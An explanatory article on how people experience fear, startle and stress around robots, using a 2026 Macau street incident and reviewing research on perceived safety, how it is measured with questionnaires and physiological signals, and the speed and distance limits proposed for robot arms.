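# Fear, stress and perceived safety around robots: is a fright without contact a harm?

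## What happens when a robot frightens someone without touching them?

Most robot safety engineering deals with injuries from robots hitting, crushing or cutting people. But people also flinch, back away or sweat around robots that never touch them, or feel uneasy for as long as the robot is near. Researchers in human–robot interaction, which studies how people and robots behave around each other, have run experiments on these reactions for more than twenty years. In March 2026, a street incident in Macau brought the subject to the attention of the police and a legislature.

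On the evening of 5 March, a woman in her seventies stopped to use her phone in the Patane neighbourhood of northern Macau, then noticed a humanoid robot behind her. The police received a call for help at about 9 p.m., according to *Macau* (2026), a report by the news agency Lusa that quotes the police. The robot had not touched her and she had no injury, but she felt ill and went to hospital. She later went home and pressed no charges, according to a police statement in CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026). In a video of the scene, she shouts at the robot that it is making her heart race. The public accounts give no diagnosis, so it is unclear whether the fright had any effect beyond making her feel ill and her heart race.

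The operator, a local man in his fifties who worked for a tutoring centre, told the police that he was testing the robot and meant to use it for promotion. They told him to stay alert when operating it and to "avoid causing danger or alarm" to passersby. The centre's head, Mak Kin Choi, said he went with the woman to hospital and took her home afterwards. IBTimes UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman Hospitalised* (2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, which is 127 centimetres tall and weighs 35 kilograms, but Lusa and CBS News say only that it looked like a Unitree model.

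Accounts differ on what the robot did before she turned round. In The Online Citizen's *Elderly woman taken to hospital after being frightened by humanoid robot* (2026), it "reportedly followed her". That article also dates the event to late February and says the police detained the operator. Neither detail matches the police account, so the article deserves less weight. Mok, in *Robot 'arrested' after elderly woman startled and sent to hospital in Macau*, writes that the robot abruptly appeared behind her. The Indian Express' *'Tech needs manners'* (2026) relays a gentler version from the centre's head. He said the woman stopped on a narrow pavement, the robot simply waited behind her, and its lights may have startled her when she turned. He had an obvious interest in that version. The police statement says only that she suddenly noticed a robot behind her, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

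It is also unclear what gesture the robot made. The Online Citizen reports that it raised its arms as if in surrender, while CBS News reports that it waved them at her. Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian* reports that the centre's head said the robot was running on a mixture of programmed movement and remote control, but it is not clear which of the two produced the gesture. Officers then led the robot away. They insisted that they "did not seize" it, and according to Mok they returned it to the operator nearby.

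Two weeks later, two members of Macau's Legislative Assembly took up the case in *Aproveitar as oportunidades de desenvolvimento da inteligência incorporada para reforçar a supervisão* (Chao and Kou, 2026). They proposed compulsory registration and liability insurance for humanoid robots in public places, along with guidelines forbidding any operation or display that frightens the public. Most of the dangers they listed were physical, such as a malfunction that kills or wounds someone. They cited the fright mainly as evidence that supervision was too weak.

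### Startle, fear and stress

"Frightened" covers several different reactions, and the woman in Patane may have had most of them within a minute.

Startle is a fast, involuntary reaction to a sudden event. The person may flinch or jerk away before working out what is there. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what they encounter. It can be pleasant and does not have to involve a flinch. In *Influence of robot motion and human factors on users' perceived safety*, Nertinger, Kirschner and colleagues (2023) use a scheme called the Expectable Motion Unit, which scales a robot's speed according to how speed and distance relate to startle or surprise.

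Fear is an emotional response to a threat that the person believes is present, even if the threat is imaginary and the belief lasts only a second. Anxiety is apprehension and tension about something that may happen. If the woman now hesitates before walking down that lane at night, she is anxious, even with no robot in sight.

Stress can last much longer than fear. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, a research survey by Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021), takes its definition of stress from the psychologists Susan Folkman and Richard Lazarus. By that definition, a person is under stress when they judge that a situation strains or exceeds their resources and endangers their well-being. Someone who works beside a fast robot arm for a whole shift could be under stress without ever feeling afraid. Discomfort is the broadest of these terms and covers any negative feeling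 that an encounter with a robot causes, including mild awkwardness.

Some researchers rate each reaction on two scales instead of naming an emotion. Arousal is the strength of the emotion, and valence is whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. A racing heart is a sign of arousal but doesn't reveal valence, since an excited child at a robot show may have one too. In Macau, the valence was clear from what the woman said.

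The definition of stress includes a judgement that psychologists call appraisal. In primary appraisal, a person judges whether something they care about is at stake, and in secondary appraisal, what they can do about it. The same event can therefore be stressful for one person and entertaining for another. The Macau video seems to show this, with curious onlookers gathered round the robot that had just frightened the woman. According to IBTimes UK, the centre also said it had shown the robot at tourist sites for six months to broadly positive responses. Tourists can see that they are watching a demonstration, and they can walk away. A woman alone with her phone on a narrow pavement at night may have had no idea who controlled the robot behind her or how to make it stop. This is a guess about her state of mind, but appraisal theory would predict a worse reaction from her than from the tourists.

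An experiment that Pollak and colleagues published in 2020 is relevant to the second judgement. According to Rubagotti and colleagues, participants worked with a collaborative robot arm (an industrial arm meant to work beside people without a fence) in two modes. The robot controlled all the operations in one mode, and the participant started each of them in the other. When people started the operations themselves, they felt more able to cope and their heart rates were lower. Control over the start of a movement seems to have mattered, though willing participants doing a cooperative task are in a different situation from someone frightened by a robot in the street.

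People also judge the same motion differently. Koert and colleagues had 25 non-experts do a pick-and-place task with a robot arm that adapted its movement to theirs. In one version the arm adapted by changing its timing, which some participants perceived as safe and others as unsafe.

Appraisal explains startle less well, because a flinch is over before the person can do much judging, but it can explain whether they then laugh or shout.

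### Being safe and feeling safe

Physical safety is freedom from bodily injury caused by the robot, and is measured by how likely an injury is and how severe it would be. Perceived safety is how safe a person judges a robot to be and how comfortable they feel near it, whatever the actual risk. That judgment and that feeling don't always match. Someone may be quite sure that a robot arm will stop in time and still hate having it swing past their face.

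Physical and perceived safety can also come apart from each other, which gives four combinations:

- Safe and feels safe. Maurtua and colleagues tested industrial arms with two protective systems, one that used cameras to stop the robot and one that limited its power and force. Participants generally perceived both as safe, Rubagotti and colleagues report.
- Safe but feels dangerous. In November 2026 a hospital in Nanjing withdrew a lifelike humanoid that it had meant to use for answering visitors' questions. The robot's head hung down, according to 新京报's *江苏一医院仿真机器人被指太吓人，医院回应：已经撤下* (2026), a Chinese news report. One resident wrote online that the hospital had nearly made them faint, as 서 (2026), in *귀신인 줄 알고 기절할 뻔”…中 병원 고객 푹 숙인 '긴 생머리 여성'*, recounts. The complaint was about its looks and posture, with no mention of an injury.
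- Dangerous but feels safe. On 12 November 2025 a humanoid robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, in Hubei province, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). A staff member was steering the robot by remote control and misjudged the safe distance.
- Dangerous and feels dangerous. A large industrial arm that swings fast through a space where people stand, with no fence and nothing to stop it, is the plain case. Arai and colleagues (2010) gave such qualities as the reason why robots cause fear and surprise: the machine looks strong enough to hurt a person, and it moves too fast and unpredictably for the person to avoid it.

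We can only infer that the children felt safe around the Xiangyang robot. 聯合新聞網's *看機器人表演竟被一腳踢掉4顆牙！5歲女童吃流質食物逾半年* (2026) describes camera footage of children standing around it, and children who feared it would presumably have kept away. But kindergarten children may also just stand where their teachers put them.

Like the Nanjing robot, the Macau robot injured nobody by contact. It still may not have been physically safe, because a 35-kilogram walking machine could fall on someone, and one evening without a collision is little evidence of how likely that is.

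In *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction*, Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) argue that physical safety is necessary for safe interaction but not sufficient. In an example they take from earlier work, a robot moves a sharp tool at very high speed close to a worker. Its controls can prevent any injury, but the worker would still be under constant stress. They count protection against hacking as a third part of safety, partly because a hacked robot might move unexpectedly and alarm its user.

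### The competing terms

Experiments are hard to compare because researchers use different terms. Rubagotti and colleagues reviewed 114 papers published up to 2020, on machines from industrial arms to drones and self-driving cars, and found no unified terminology. They treat psychological safety, mental safety and subjective safety as synonyms of perceived safety, and trust and comfort as related ideas with wider meanings. In their classification, stress, fear, anxiety and surprise express a lack of perceived safety.

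The survey marks which of the last six terms each paper deals with. Adding up the entries gives the following picture (a paper can count under several terms):

| Term | Papers, of 114 | Meaning in robotics, according to Rubagotti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 71 | The robot behaves acceptably and does not seem likely to harm anyone |
| Trust | 28 | The person trusts the robot not to harm them |
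| Fear | 20 | No explicit definition found |
| Stress | 14 | Strain from changed work, the robot's closeness and movement, or loss of control |
| Anxiety | 13 | Anxiety or fear that keeps people from interacting with robots |
| Surprise | 9 | No direct definition; linked to unexpected robot behaviour |

Most of this research is about comfort. Less of it is about fear, which the field had not defined for itself. A finding that people were "less comfortable" when a robot came closer is weak evidence that they were afraid of it.

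The synonyms are also less interchangeable than the survey suggests. It quotes a definition from Lasota and colleagues in which psychological safety requires that no feature of the robot, including its motion, gaze and speech, causes discomfort or stress. Sakata and colleagues require only that people feel no fear or surprise. A robot that tires people without alarming them would meet this definition but not the one from Lasota and colleagues. Akalin and colleagues quote a third definition, from Matsas and colleagues, which counts the user's vigilance towards the robot as part of mental safety, so a person who has stopped watching the robot lacks part of it, however relaxed they feel.

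### How researchers group the causes

Akalin and colleagues built their taxonomy from the literature and three of their own user studies. It has six main factors: the context of use, comfort, experience and familiarity, trust, the sense of control, and how predictable and transparent the robot's actions are. In one of their studies, 124 people watched videos of an elder-care robot, and 27 of them left comments. They liked the scenes in which the user took the initiative and the robot stayed passive, which suggested that control matters. Some said they would feel safer with a robot that looks for lost objects at home than with one that reminds them to take important medication.

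Designers cannot change a person's history or temperament, but they can change the robot. The taxonomy puts what they can change into four groups:

- functional properties, such as warnings, emergency buttons and the level of autonomy
- action and movement, such as speed, distance and approach direction
- physical properties, such as size and human likeness
- social properties, such as gaze and communication

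The Macau encounter involved all of these factors. The robot apparently gave no warning that the woman noticed, it was close behind her, it had a human shape, and it moved its arms in response to her shouting. Its position alone may have contributed a good deal to her fright. Akalin and colleagues cite a study by Young and colleagues in which people leading a robot on a leash felt less safe and less in control when it followed behind them than when it went in front.

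The taxonomy is an admittedly incomplete list of candidates. It includes no causal links between the robot's properties and the six factors, because the literature does not make those links clear. It is also partly circular, since it lists comfort as an influence on perceived safety when comfort is already half of what perceived safety means. In a later experiment with 27 young adults, Akalin and colleagues altered the robot's behaviour to disturb comfort, perceived safety, control or trust, and the participants' ratings of all four correlated. This could mean that one feeling influences another, or that people were giving much the same answer four times.

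It is unclear how much of the fear comes from a robot's speed, distance, unpredictability, size or looks, and how much from the person who meets it. It is also unclear whether these reactions count as harm. Rubagotti and colleagues write that continuous stress near a robot can damage health in ways harder to see than the effects of a collision. In the Macau case, the police recorded no injury, although the woman needed hospital treatment.

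## How are fear and stress around robots measured?

Nobody measured how frightened the woman in Macau was. In a laboratory, researchers could have given her a questionnaire, recorded her pulse and sweating, coded her movements from video, or given her a button to press whenever she felt uneasy. Rubagotti and colleagues sort the methods in their 114 papers into these four groups. Questionnaires are by far the most common and are often the only method used. Researchers recorded bodily signals in only 23 of the studies, and 16 of those used industrial arms, probably because people usually sit still in front of an arm and are easy to attach sensors to.

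### Questionnaires

*Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) introduced the five Godspeed questionnaires, one of which covers perceived safety. After meeting the robot, people rate their emotional state on three five-point scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. This takes seconds, but it is little more than a check on mood. The third scale is also odd because few people use the word "quiescent", the calm end comes first instead of last as in the other two, and a surprise can be pleasant.

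Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, object that Godspeed's three safety items are all about emotion, and that none covers whether the person expects to get hurt or is on guard. They also think "safety" is the wrong thing to ask about, since people rarely notice feeling safe until they stop feeling safe. Researchers still use Godspeed partly because earlier researchers did. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of robot arms worn on the back, includes it "mainly for comparability with prior work".

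The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS) measures what people think of robots in general. Six of its fourteen items concern interacting with robots, five concern robots' influence on society, and three concern emotions during an interaction. A researcher can use it to check whether a group of volunteers is unusually hostile to robots, but not whether a particular movement frightened them. The Robot Anxiety Scale comes closer to measuring that kind of fear, with items on unpredictable actions and on a robot's motions or approach. In the Robotic Social Attribute Scale, people describe the robot with words such as "scary" and "dangerous", which they can do without being scared themselves.

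The survey by Rubagotti and colleagues lists only 13 of the 114 papers as using these standard scales or one other. Most of the other researchers presumably wrote their own questions, which makes their scores hard to compare.

Molan and colleagues built the Perceived Danger Scale to fill the gap. They define perceived danger as the expectation of harm from a real or imagined interaction. People answer twelve questions on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely", and the average is their score. The questions cover four dimensions:

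- affective states: how nervous, anxious and stressed the person would feel
- physical vulnerability: how exposed to injury they would be, how severely they might be injured, and how likely the robot was to cause pain
- ominousness: how menacing, threatening and intimidating the robot was
- cognitive readiness: how alert, vigilant and cautious they would be

Because of the last dimension, an experienced worker who calmly watches a robot gets a higher danger score than one who ignores it. That is reasonable for a measure of danger, but it makes the total a poor measure of fear. Looking at the first three questions separately, which the scale allows, is a better way to measure fear.

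The team validated the scale in four experiments. In the first experiment, 340 people online each watched one of four videos and answered 22 candidate questions as if they were the person on screen. The answers fell into the four groups above, but the groups correlated strongly with each other (0.59 to 0.81), so the team treats perceived danger as one general quality with four parts. In the second, another 159 people watched new videos and answered the final twelve questions. Their answers fitted that structure better than a single factor or four separate ones.

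The third experiment compared the new scale with Godspeed. Two more groups, of 104 and 124 people, watched three videos, filled in both scales, and then ranked the robots, one group by danger and the other by safety. The new scale predicted both rankings better. On a standard index of fit where lower is better, it scored 511.1 against Godspeed's 607.4 for danger, and 600.4 against 732.3 for safety. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Godspeed's instructions have people rate their own emotional state, while the new scale's have them imagine being the person in the video. Someone watching at home may be relaxed while a robot arm throws a stranger out of a chair. The new scale also has twelve questions to Godspeed's three, so it can separate the videos more finely.

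Only the fourth experiment involved a real robot. Twenty-one people stood and watched a Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, take a screwdriver from a board, walk towards them and drop it about a metre away. It walked at 0.5 metres per second in one trial and 2 metres per second in the other. The average score rose from 2.09 to 2.37, a statistically significant but small difference. Molan and colleagues had expected the difference to be small because they had made the test "extremely safe". The robot started 4 metres away and could not travel more than 3, a timer would halt it if it overran, and someone kept an emergency stop ready. The team told participants about these protections beforehand for the sake of their psychological safety. The scale can therefore register a difference in speed near the bottom of its range, but no one in these experiments filled it in after a real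 scare.

### Skin conductance

People answer questionnaires after the event, and they may misremember or not be fully honest. Researchers can also measure sweating, which is harder to fake. They attach electrodes to two fingers of one hand, pass a very small current between them and record how well the skin conducts it, in microsiemens. The recording shows a level that varies a lot between people and drifts slowly during a session, with quick peaks on top called skin conductance responses.

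Researchers mark the moment of an event on the recording so they can tie a peak to it. In *SRL Proxemics*, the baseline is the five seconds before the mark, and the response is the highest point between one and five seconds after it, since sweat takes a moment to appear. The researchers took logarithms to keep a few very large responses from dominating, then converted the results to z-scores, which give the distance from an average in standard deviations.

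A z-score can compare a person's response with their own other responses, as in this invented example. A woman's skin conductance averages 4.00 microsiemens in the five seconds before a robot arm starts to move and peaks at 4.60 three seconds after, a response of 0.60. Researchers commonly add 1 before taking the natural logarithm, which gives ln(1.60) = 0.47. If her responses to all the arm's movements average 0.25 after the logarithm, with a standard deviation of 0.11, her z-score is (0.47 − 0.25) / 0.11 = 2.0. The conductance of the man next to her rises from 12.00 to 12.20, a response of 0.20, or 0.18 after the logarithm. His average is 0.10 and his standard deviation is 0.04, so his z-score is also 2.0.

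The correction makes it possible to compare two people who sweat very differently, but the corrected score doesn't show how frightened a person was. A z-score of 2.0 means that the woman reacted much more strongly to this movement than to the others. If all the movements were mild, the least mild of them would still get a high score.

A peak in the right window may also be unrelated to the robot. The doctoral thesis *Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kulić, 2005) notes that small peaks often occur without any stimulus. The response also weakens with repetition, which makes movements shown late in a session seem less stressful. Electrode placement matters too, because sweat glands are usually most active on the palms and soles, according to *A Review on Human Comfort Factors, Measurements, and Improvements in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Yan and Jia, 2022). People who have to use their hands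 can't easily wear finger electrodes, so in *SRL Proxemics* the sensors were on the forearm.

### Heart rate and its variability

Electrodes on the chest pick up the electrical signal of each heartbeat. Software finds the sharp spike in each beat and calculates the heart rate from the time between spikes. Kulić averaged the rate over three beats and expressed it relative to the person's own average, since 80 beats per minute may be high for one person and normal for another.

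Some of her participants flinched when the arm moved fast, and their shoulder and abdominal muscles produced electrical noise that the software counted as extra heartbeats. She expected real changes of 2 to 15 beats per minute, so she discarded any reading more than 30 above the recent average. Heart recordings may therefore be least reliable in the seconds when someone is frightened.

Heart rate can also fall instead of rising, and it often slows at first when people turn their attention to something new around them. Of the 36 people who watched Kulić's robot arm, 10 showed this slowing and only 3 showed an increase. The amount of slowing didn't depend on how the arm moved. Heart rate was therefore sometimes a sign that people had noticed the arm, but rarely a measure of how much it bothered them.

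Heart-rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats varies. If four successive intervals last 800, 850, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the heart rate is about 73 beats per minute, and each interval differs from the next by 50, 60 and 40 milliseconds in turn. A common measure of variability, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference, which here is about 51 milliseconds. RMSSD tends to fall under mental stress. Other measures split the variation into slow and fast rhythms and compare their strength.

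Yan and Jia point out that these rhythm-based measures usually need about five minutes of recording, and many robot experiments are shorter than that. A startle is also too short. The findings they review also conflict. In one study a simple measure of variability fell when healthy people were under acute stress, and in another it rose when people had to give a difficult speech. Talking may explain the difference, because it changes breathing, which affects the heartbeat. Heart rate variability is better suited to measuring stress during a work shift beside a robot arm than during a brief encounter with a robot on a pavement.

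### Can the body show that someone is afraid?

Like a racing heart, sweating can come from excitement as well as fear. It can also come from effort. Yan and Jia cite experiments in which skin conductance rose with the difficulty of a mental task, and Rubagotti and colleagues add that muscle contraction disturbs it. A worker who lifts parts beside a robot arm could look stressed on the recording just because the work is hard.

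Dana Kulić and Elizabeth Croft tried to get around this problem by also recording the corrugator muscle, which pulls the eyebrows together in a frown, as a sign of valence. Other researchers had found that in most people this muscle tensed at unpleasant pictures. In the experiment in Kulić's thesis, each of the 36 participants sat facing a robot arm, rested for at least 30 seconds to provide a baseline, and watched 12 movements that differed in path and speed. After each movement, they rated their anxiety, calm and surprise from 1 to 5. A program also estimated their arousal and valence from skin conductance, heart rate and the frown muscle, using 17 if–then rules such as "if skin conductance is high, arousal is high".

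To check the arousal estimates, Kulić took each person's strongest answer (anxiety, surprise or lack of calm) as their reported arousal and sorted it into three levels. The 432 cases came out as follows:

| Estimated from bodily signals | Reported low | Reported medium | Reported high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Medium | 80 | 125 | 45 |
| High | 20 | 54 | 101 |

The program recognised 101 of the 146 strong reactions, or 69%, and never classified one as low arousal. It recognised only 4 of the 104 cases in which people said they felt little. Overall, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 42% for a program that always answered "medium". Some of its apparent errors may have been correct readings of arousal, because a person who enjoyed watching the arm would be aroused but still report little anxiety.

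The valence estimate failed. Activity in most participants' frown muscles hardly changed while the arm moved. It increased afterwards, while people were thinking about their answers. Kulić concluded that this activity had more to do with thinking than with instinctive reactions such as startle.

In *Affective state estimation for human-robot interaction* (2007), Kulić and Croft replaced the fixed rules with hidden Markov models, which learn how signals typically change over time in each emotional state. They trained and validated the models on data from the same 36 people. Rubagotti and colleagues write in their survey that models fitted to the individual user could estimate valence, but they give no accuracy figure. Even if the fitted models work well, they can't be used for strangers in the street, because fitting a model to someone requires recordings of that person's earlier reactions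 to robots.

### Behaviour and devices

Researchers can also watch what people do, which requires no sensors. They measure how close people let a robot come, how they turn towards it and how often they check on it, or go through video and mark each flinch and step back. This works with small children and others who can't fill in a questionnaire, and it is the only one of the four methods that anyone could apply to the Macau footage. Rubagotti and colleagues write that as people feel safer, they keep less distance and look at a possible source of danger less often.

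Both signs are ambiguous. A person may stand close to a robot out of curiosity or because the task requires it, and may look at it for a long time out of interest. Marking video is also slow and tiring, as Yan and Jia note, and the person doing it may miss things. Software that reads faces does not yet solve this, because it recognizes basic emotions such as fear and surprise only partially and with posed expressions, according to *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023).

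Koay and colleagues gave people a handheld device to signal discomfort as it happened. By matching its time-stamped record to the video, researchers can see which robot action came just before each press and how long the discomfort lasted. Zoghbi and colleagues adapted a joystick for a similar purpose. Yan and Jia note that people press by accident, press too hard when suddenly alarmed, can't keep their pressure consistent over a long session, and forget the device once absorbed in a task. Someone assembling parts with a robot may not have a free hand. The method suits unease that builds slowly, as when a robot gradually comes too close, but not a startle, which is over before anyone decides to press.

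### Do the measures agree?

In Kulić's data, arousal estimated from the body correlated moderately with reported anxiety (0.54) and reported surprise (0.56). The robot arm's speed drove both arousal and anxiety, and both rose when it moved faster. Her published correlations imply that with speed held constant, the correlation between the two drops to about 0.2. Among movements at the same speed, someone's skin conductance and heart rate therefore revealed little about how anxious they would say they were.

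Sometimes one kind of measure detects an effect and another doesn't. Kulić describes an experiment by Nonaka and colleagues with a humanoid robot in virtual reality, in which people reported more fear and surprise as the robot moved faster, but their heart rates showed no relationship to its motion. It is hard to know which measure to believe. Yan and Jia write that researchers commonly treat people's own ratings as the truth when building models from bodily signals. That is defensible for comfort, which is a feeling, but it means that bodily signals can't serve as an independent check on questionnaires, because they are judged by how well they agree with them.

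General attitudes toward robots are also weak predictors of reactions to them. Molan and colleagues gave all their participants a short questionnaire on negative attitudes toward robots (a different one from NARS). The highest correlation between its scores and perceived danger was 0.55. The correlations were 0.24 and 0.23 in the third experiment, and 0.19 (not significant) with the live robot.

### Small samples and protected volunteers

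In *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (2024), Gupta, Shin and colleagues reported what they believed was the first analysis of bodily responses to robots moving freely around people. Seventeen people sat in a laboratory laid out like a flat while two four-legged robots, a Spot and a smaller Unitree Go1, walked about. The participants wore a thin chest sensor for heart signals and a wristwatch for skin conductance, because cables and clinical equipment can themselves cause stress. A program trained on the other participants' signals classified whether robots were present from a new person's signals, correctly identifying 82.5% of the robot periods and 70% of the baseline periods.

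Gupta and colleagues call these signals indirect proxies for stress. Their baseline is another reason for caution, because it was a nature video chosen to relax people. Two walking robots are more interesting than a nature video even to someone who isn't worried by them, so a good part of the difference could come from attention rather than stress.

The study also shows how easily results from 17 people can change with the analysis. When the team pooled all the measurements, people seemed more stressed by two robots together than by one. When the team compared each person's skin conductance responses across trials, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.139). Pooling can make a sample look larger than it is because it treats repeated measurements from one person as if they came from different people. Other studies are about as small, with 18 participants in *SRL Proxemics* and 21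 in the live test with Spot. Studies this small can detect large effects, but a null result from one of them is only weak evidence that there is no effect. Most of these studies are also short.

Unlike the woman in Macau, laboratory volunteers can leave, as the tourists at the robot's demonstrations could, and they know that someone is watching over them, so their fear is probably milder than a bystander's. A comparison between a fast and a slow robot can still be valid, since the volunteers are equally protected in both conditions. But a distance or speed at which they felt fine is a much less reliable guide to what a stranger would tolerate.

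The same precautions affect which moments enter the data. In *SRL Proxemics*, the worn arms were softly padded and limited in speed, a hidden person steered them, and participants had a stop button within reach. The researchers chose people with experience of interactive technology so that novelty wouldn't distract them. If an arm slipped and touched someone unexpectedly, the team restarted the trial and analysed only the repeat. Such slips were rare, and leaving them out is sensible in a study of where people want an arm to move, but it also removes the moments most likely to have frightened participants.

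## How fast and how close can a robot arm move before people become stressed?

Most robot arms stay in one place, so researchers can show every volunteer the same movement and change only its speed or the point where it stops. In these experiments, people generally react more strongly when an arm moves faster or comes closer, but it is much less clear at what speed or distance they become stressed.

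### Speed

The 36-person experiment in Kulić's 2005 thesis is still a useful test of speed. Kulić and Croft describe the movements in detail in *Safe motion planning for human-robot interaction*. The robot was a CRS A460, a laboratory arm that can lift 1 kilogram. In one task, it moved to a point on the volunteer's right and then to a point close in front of them, as if fetching an object. In the other, it reached straight out to the same point in front of them and drew back.

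Two programs each planned a path for each of the two tasks. The ordinary one steered the arm to the goal and around obstacles, while the safety-oriented one also kept the arm's weight pulled in and away from the person. The arm followed each of the four paths at full speed, half speed and a tenth of full speed.

The published analysis shows how much of the variation in people's ratings went with each thing that Kulić and Croft changed:

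| Source of variation | Anxiety | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 42% | 47% |
| Choice of program | 1% | 1% |
| Program mattering more at some speeds than others | 1% | 1% |
| Everything else, including differences between people | 55% | 51% |

The safety-oriented paths made people less anxious and less surprised, but only at half speed and full speed. At a tenth of full speed, the choice of program made no difference. The benefit at higher speeds was small, and differences in speed may explain part of it. The two programs produced the same peak speeds, but their average speeds could differ by up to 10%, so the safety-oriented movements may have been slower on average.

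Acceleration could explain part of the speed effect too. When an arm follows the same path ten times as fast, its acceleration rises a hundredfold, because its speed changes ten times as much in a tenth of the time. This experiment can't separate the effects of speed and acceleration, so people may have been reacting more to how abruptly the arm started and stopped than to how fast it moved in between.

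A virtual-reality study twenty years later had similar results. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), Haney, Ammons and Choi had 56 people share a pick-and-place task with a simulated arm, and varied the arm's size, speed and degrees of freedom (roughly, how many ways it can bend and turn). Ratings of surprise and fear rose significantly with speed. Speed affected these ratings more than it affected people's behaviour or task performance. A virtual arm can't hit anyone, which may be one reason people reported more fear without acting very differently. Their fear rose even though they presumably knew they were in no danger.

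### The limits proposed in 2010

The most specific recommendations come from Tamio Arai and his colleagues in Japan, who studied factory cells where an industrial arm helps one worker assemble a product. *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators Induced by the Assembly Support* (Kato and Arai, 2009) reported that emotional stress increased when the arm approached faster and when it was closer to the worker.

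A year later, in *Assessment of operator stress induced by robot collaboration in assembly*, Arai, Kato and Fujita studied the effects of a robot arm's speed, its distance from the worker and advance notice of its movement. They measured skin potential, a voltage on the skin that changes with sweating, and asked people to rate their fear, surprise, tiredness and discomfort. According to Rubagotti and colleagues, the study concluded that an arm should stay at least 2 metres away and never exceed 0.5 metres per second to avoid causing workers mental strain. Advance notice also reduced the strain significantly.

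The 2-metre limit can't apply to every job, because nobody can take a part from an arm that is 2 metres away. Fujita, Kato and Tamio (2010) dealt with that case in *Assessment of operators' mental strain induced by hand-over motion of industrial robot* (they appear to be the same three people, with Arai listed under his first name). They recommended a speed below 0.5 metres per second or a path that isn't straight, and said that the operator should know the speed before the arm moves. A faster movement could apparently be acceptable on a curved path, so 0.5 metres per second was not an absolute limit even for them.

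The path seems to have mattered less to Kulić and Croft's volunteers, whose ratings did not differ significantly between the task in which the arm came from the side and the one in which it came head-on. But both movements ended at the same point in front of the person, and a movement from the side isn't necessarily curved, so the two findings don't really conflict.

Advance notice may help because it gives people time to get ready, even if the arm moves just as fast and comes just as close. But more information can also increase stress, as it did in Kato and Arai's 2009 experiment when they added voice guidance and an optical pointer to written instructions. Those instructions were about the assembly work, not the robot's movements, but workers might also find it tiring to hear a warning before every movement.

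### Closer than half a metre

People who work with collaborative arms are often much closer to them than 2 metres. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested these shorter distances in *Cobot Motion Planning Algorithm for Ensuring Human Safety Based on Behavioral Dynamics*, using a Sawyer collaborative arm and 41 volunteers (29 men and 12 women), most of them aged 20 to 30.

The arm picked up a building block from a table and moved it towards the volunteer's face at a constant speed. It stopped 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres short and stayed there for 10 seconds. Then it went back, waited another 10 seconds, and repeated the movement towards the chest and finally the abdomen. Liu and colleagues used speeds of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 metre per second, so each person went through 12 combinations of speed and distance, or 36 approaches in total.

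They recorded the skin conductance response to each approach and divided it by the same person's largest response. A score of 1 is therefore that person's strongest reaction, and 0.5 is a reaction half as strong. After averaging the scores over all the volunteers, they fitted an equation of this form for each part of the body:

S = z + a·d + b·v + c·d² + e·v² + f·d·v

S is the expected score, d is the distance at which the arm stops, v is its speed, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The last term lets the effect of speed vary with distance.

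Liu and colleagues then checked the equations against measurements from six people and found them between 64% and 86% accurate. They also gave each person a sensitivity factor, which ranged from 0.81 to 1.73. This suggests that the same approach by the robot affected the most sensitive person about twice as much as the least sensitive.

The equations are limited evidence of how speed, distance and body part affect stress, because Liu and colleagues give no significance test for any of these effects. The arm also approached the head first, then the chest, then the abdomen. These responses weaken with repetition, so a smaller reaction to the abdomen approaches may only mean that they came last. Like z-scores, the scores are relative to each person's own reactions, so they can't show whether any approach was stressful.

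### Time to contact

Speed and distance together determine how long a person has before an arm could reach them. This time to contact is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For an arm 1 metre away and closing at 0.5 metres per second, it is 2 seconds.

The closing speed can be lower than the arm's own speed. If an arm moves at 1 metre per second at 60 degrees to the line between it and the person, the gap shrinks at 0.5 metres per second. This may partly explain why Fujita and colleagues found non-straight movements less stressful.

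Suppose one arm is 0.4 metres from a worker's chest and approaching at 0.2 metres per second, while another is 2 metres away and approaching at 1 metre per second. Either arm would reach the worker in 2 seconds if it kept going (0.4 / 0.2 = 2 and 2 / 1 = 2). If people respond only to time to contact, the two should be equally stressful. If they respond only to speed, the second should be worse, and if they respond only to distance, the first should be. Both are unacceptable under the 2010 recommendations, because the first is too close and the second is too fast.

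Rubagotti and colleagues cite three papers in which people accepted relatively high speeds and accelerations when the arm was further away. We would expect this if time to contact mattered, but also if speed and closeness each added to stress separately, because extra distance would then make up for extra speed. A better test would be to double both the speed and the distance, which keeps time to contact the same. If time to contact is all that matters, people's reactions should also stay the same.

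Kulić and Croft's experiment can't provide this test. Their arm followed the same paths at every speed, so a faster movement always left less time. Liu and colleagues varied both speed and distance, which is more useful. Their settings imply the following times to contact just before the arm stopped:

| Speed | Stopping 0.5 m away | Stopping 0.3 m away | Stopping 0.1 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.00 s | 0.60 s | 0.20 s |
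| 0.7 m/s | 0.71 s | 0.43 s | 0.14 s |
| 0.9 m/s | 0.56 s | 0.33 s | 0.11 s |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.50 s | 0.30 s | 0.10 s |

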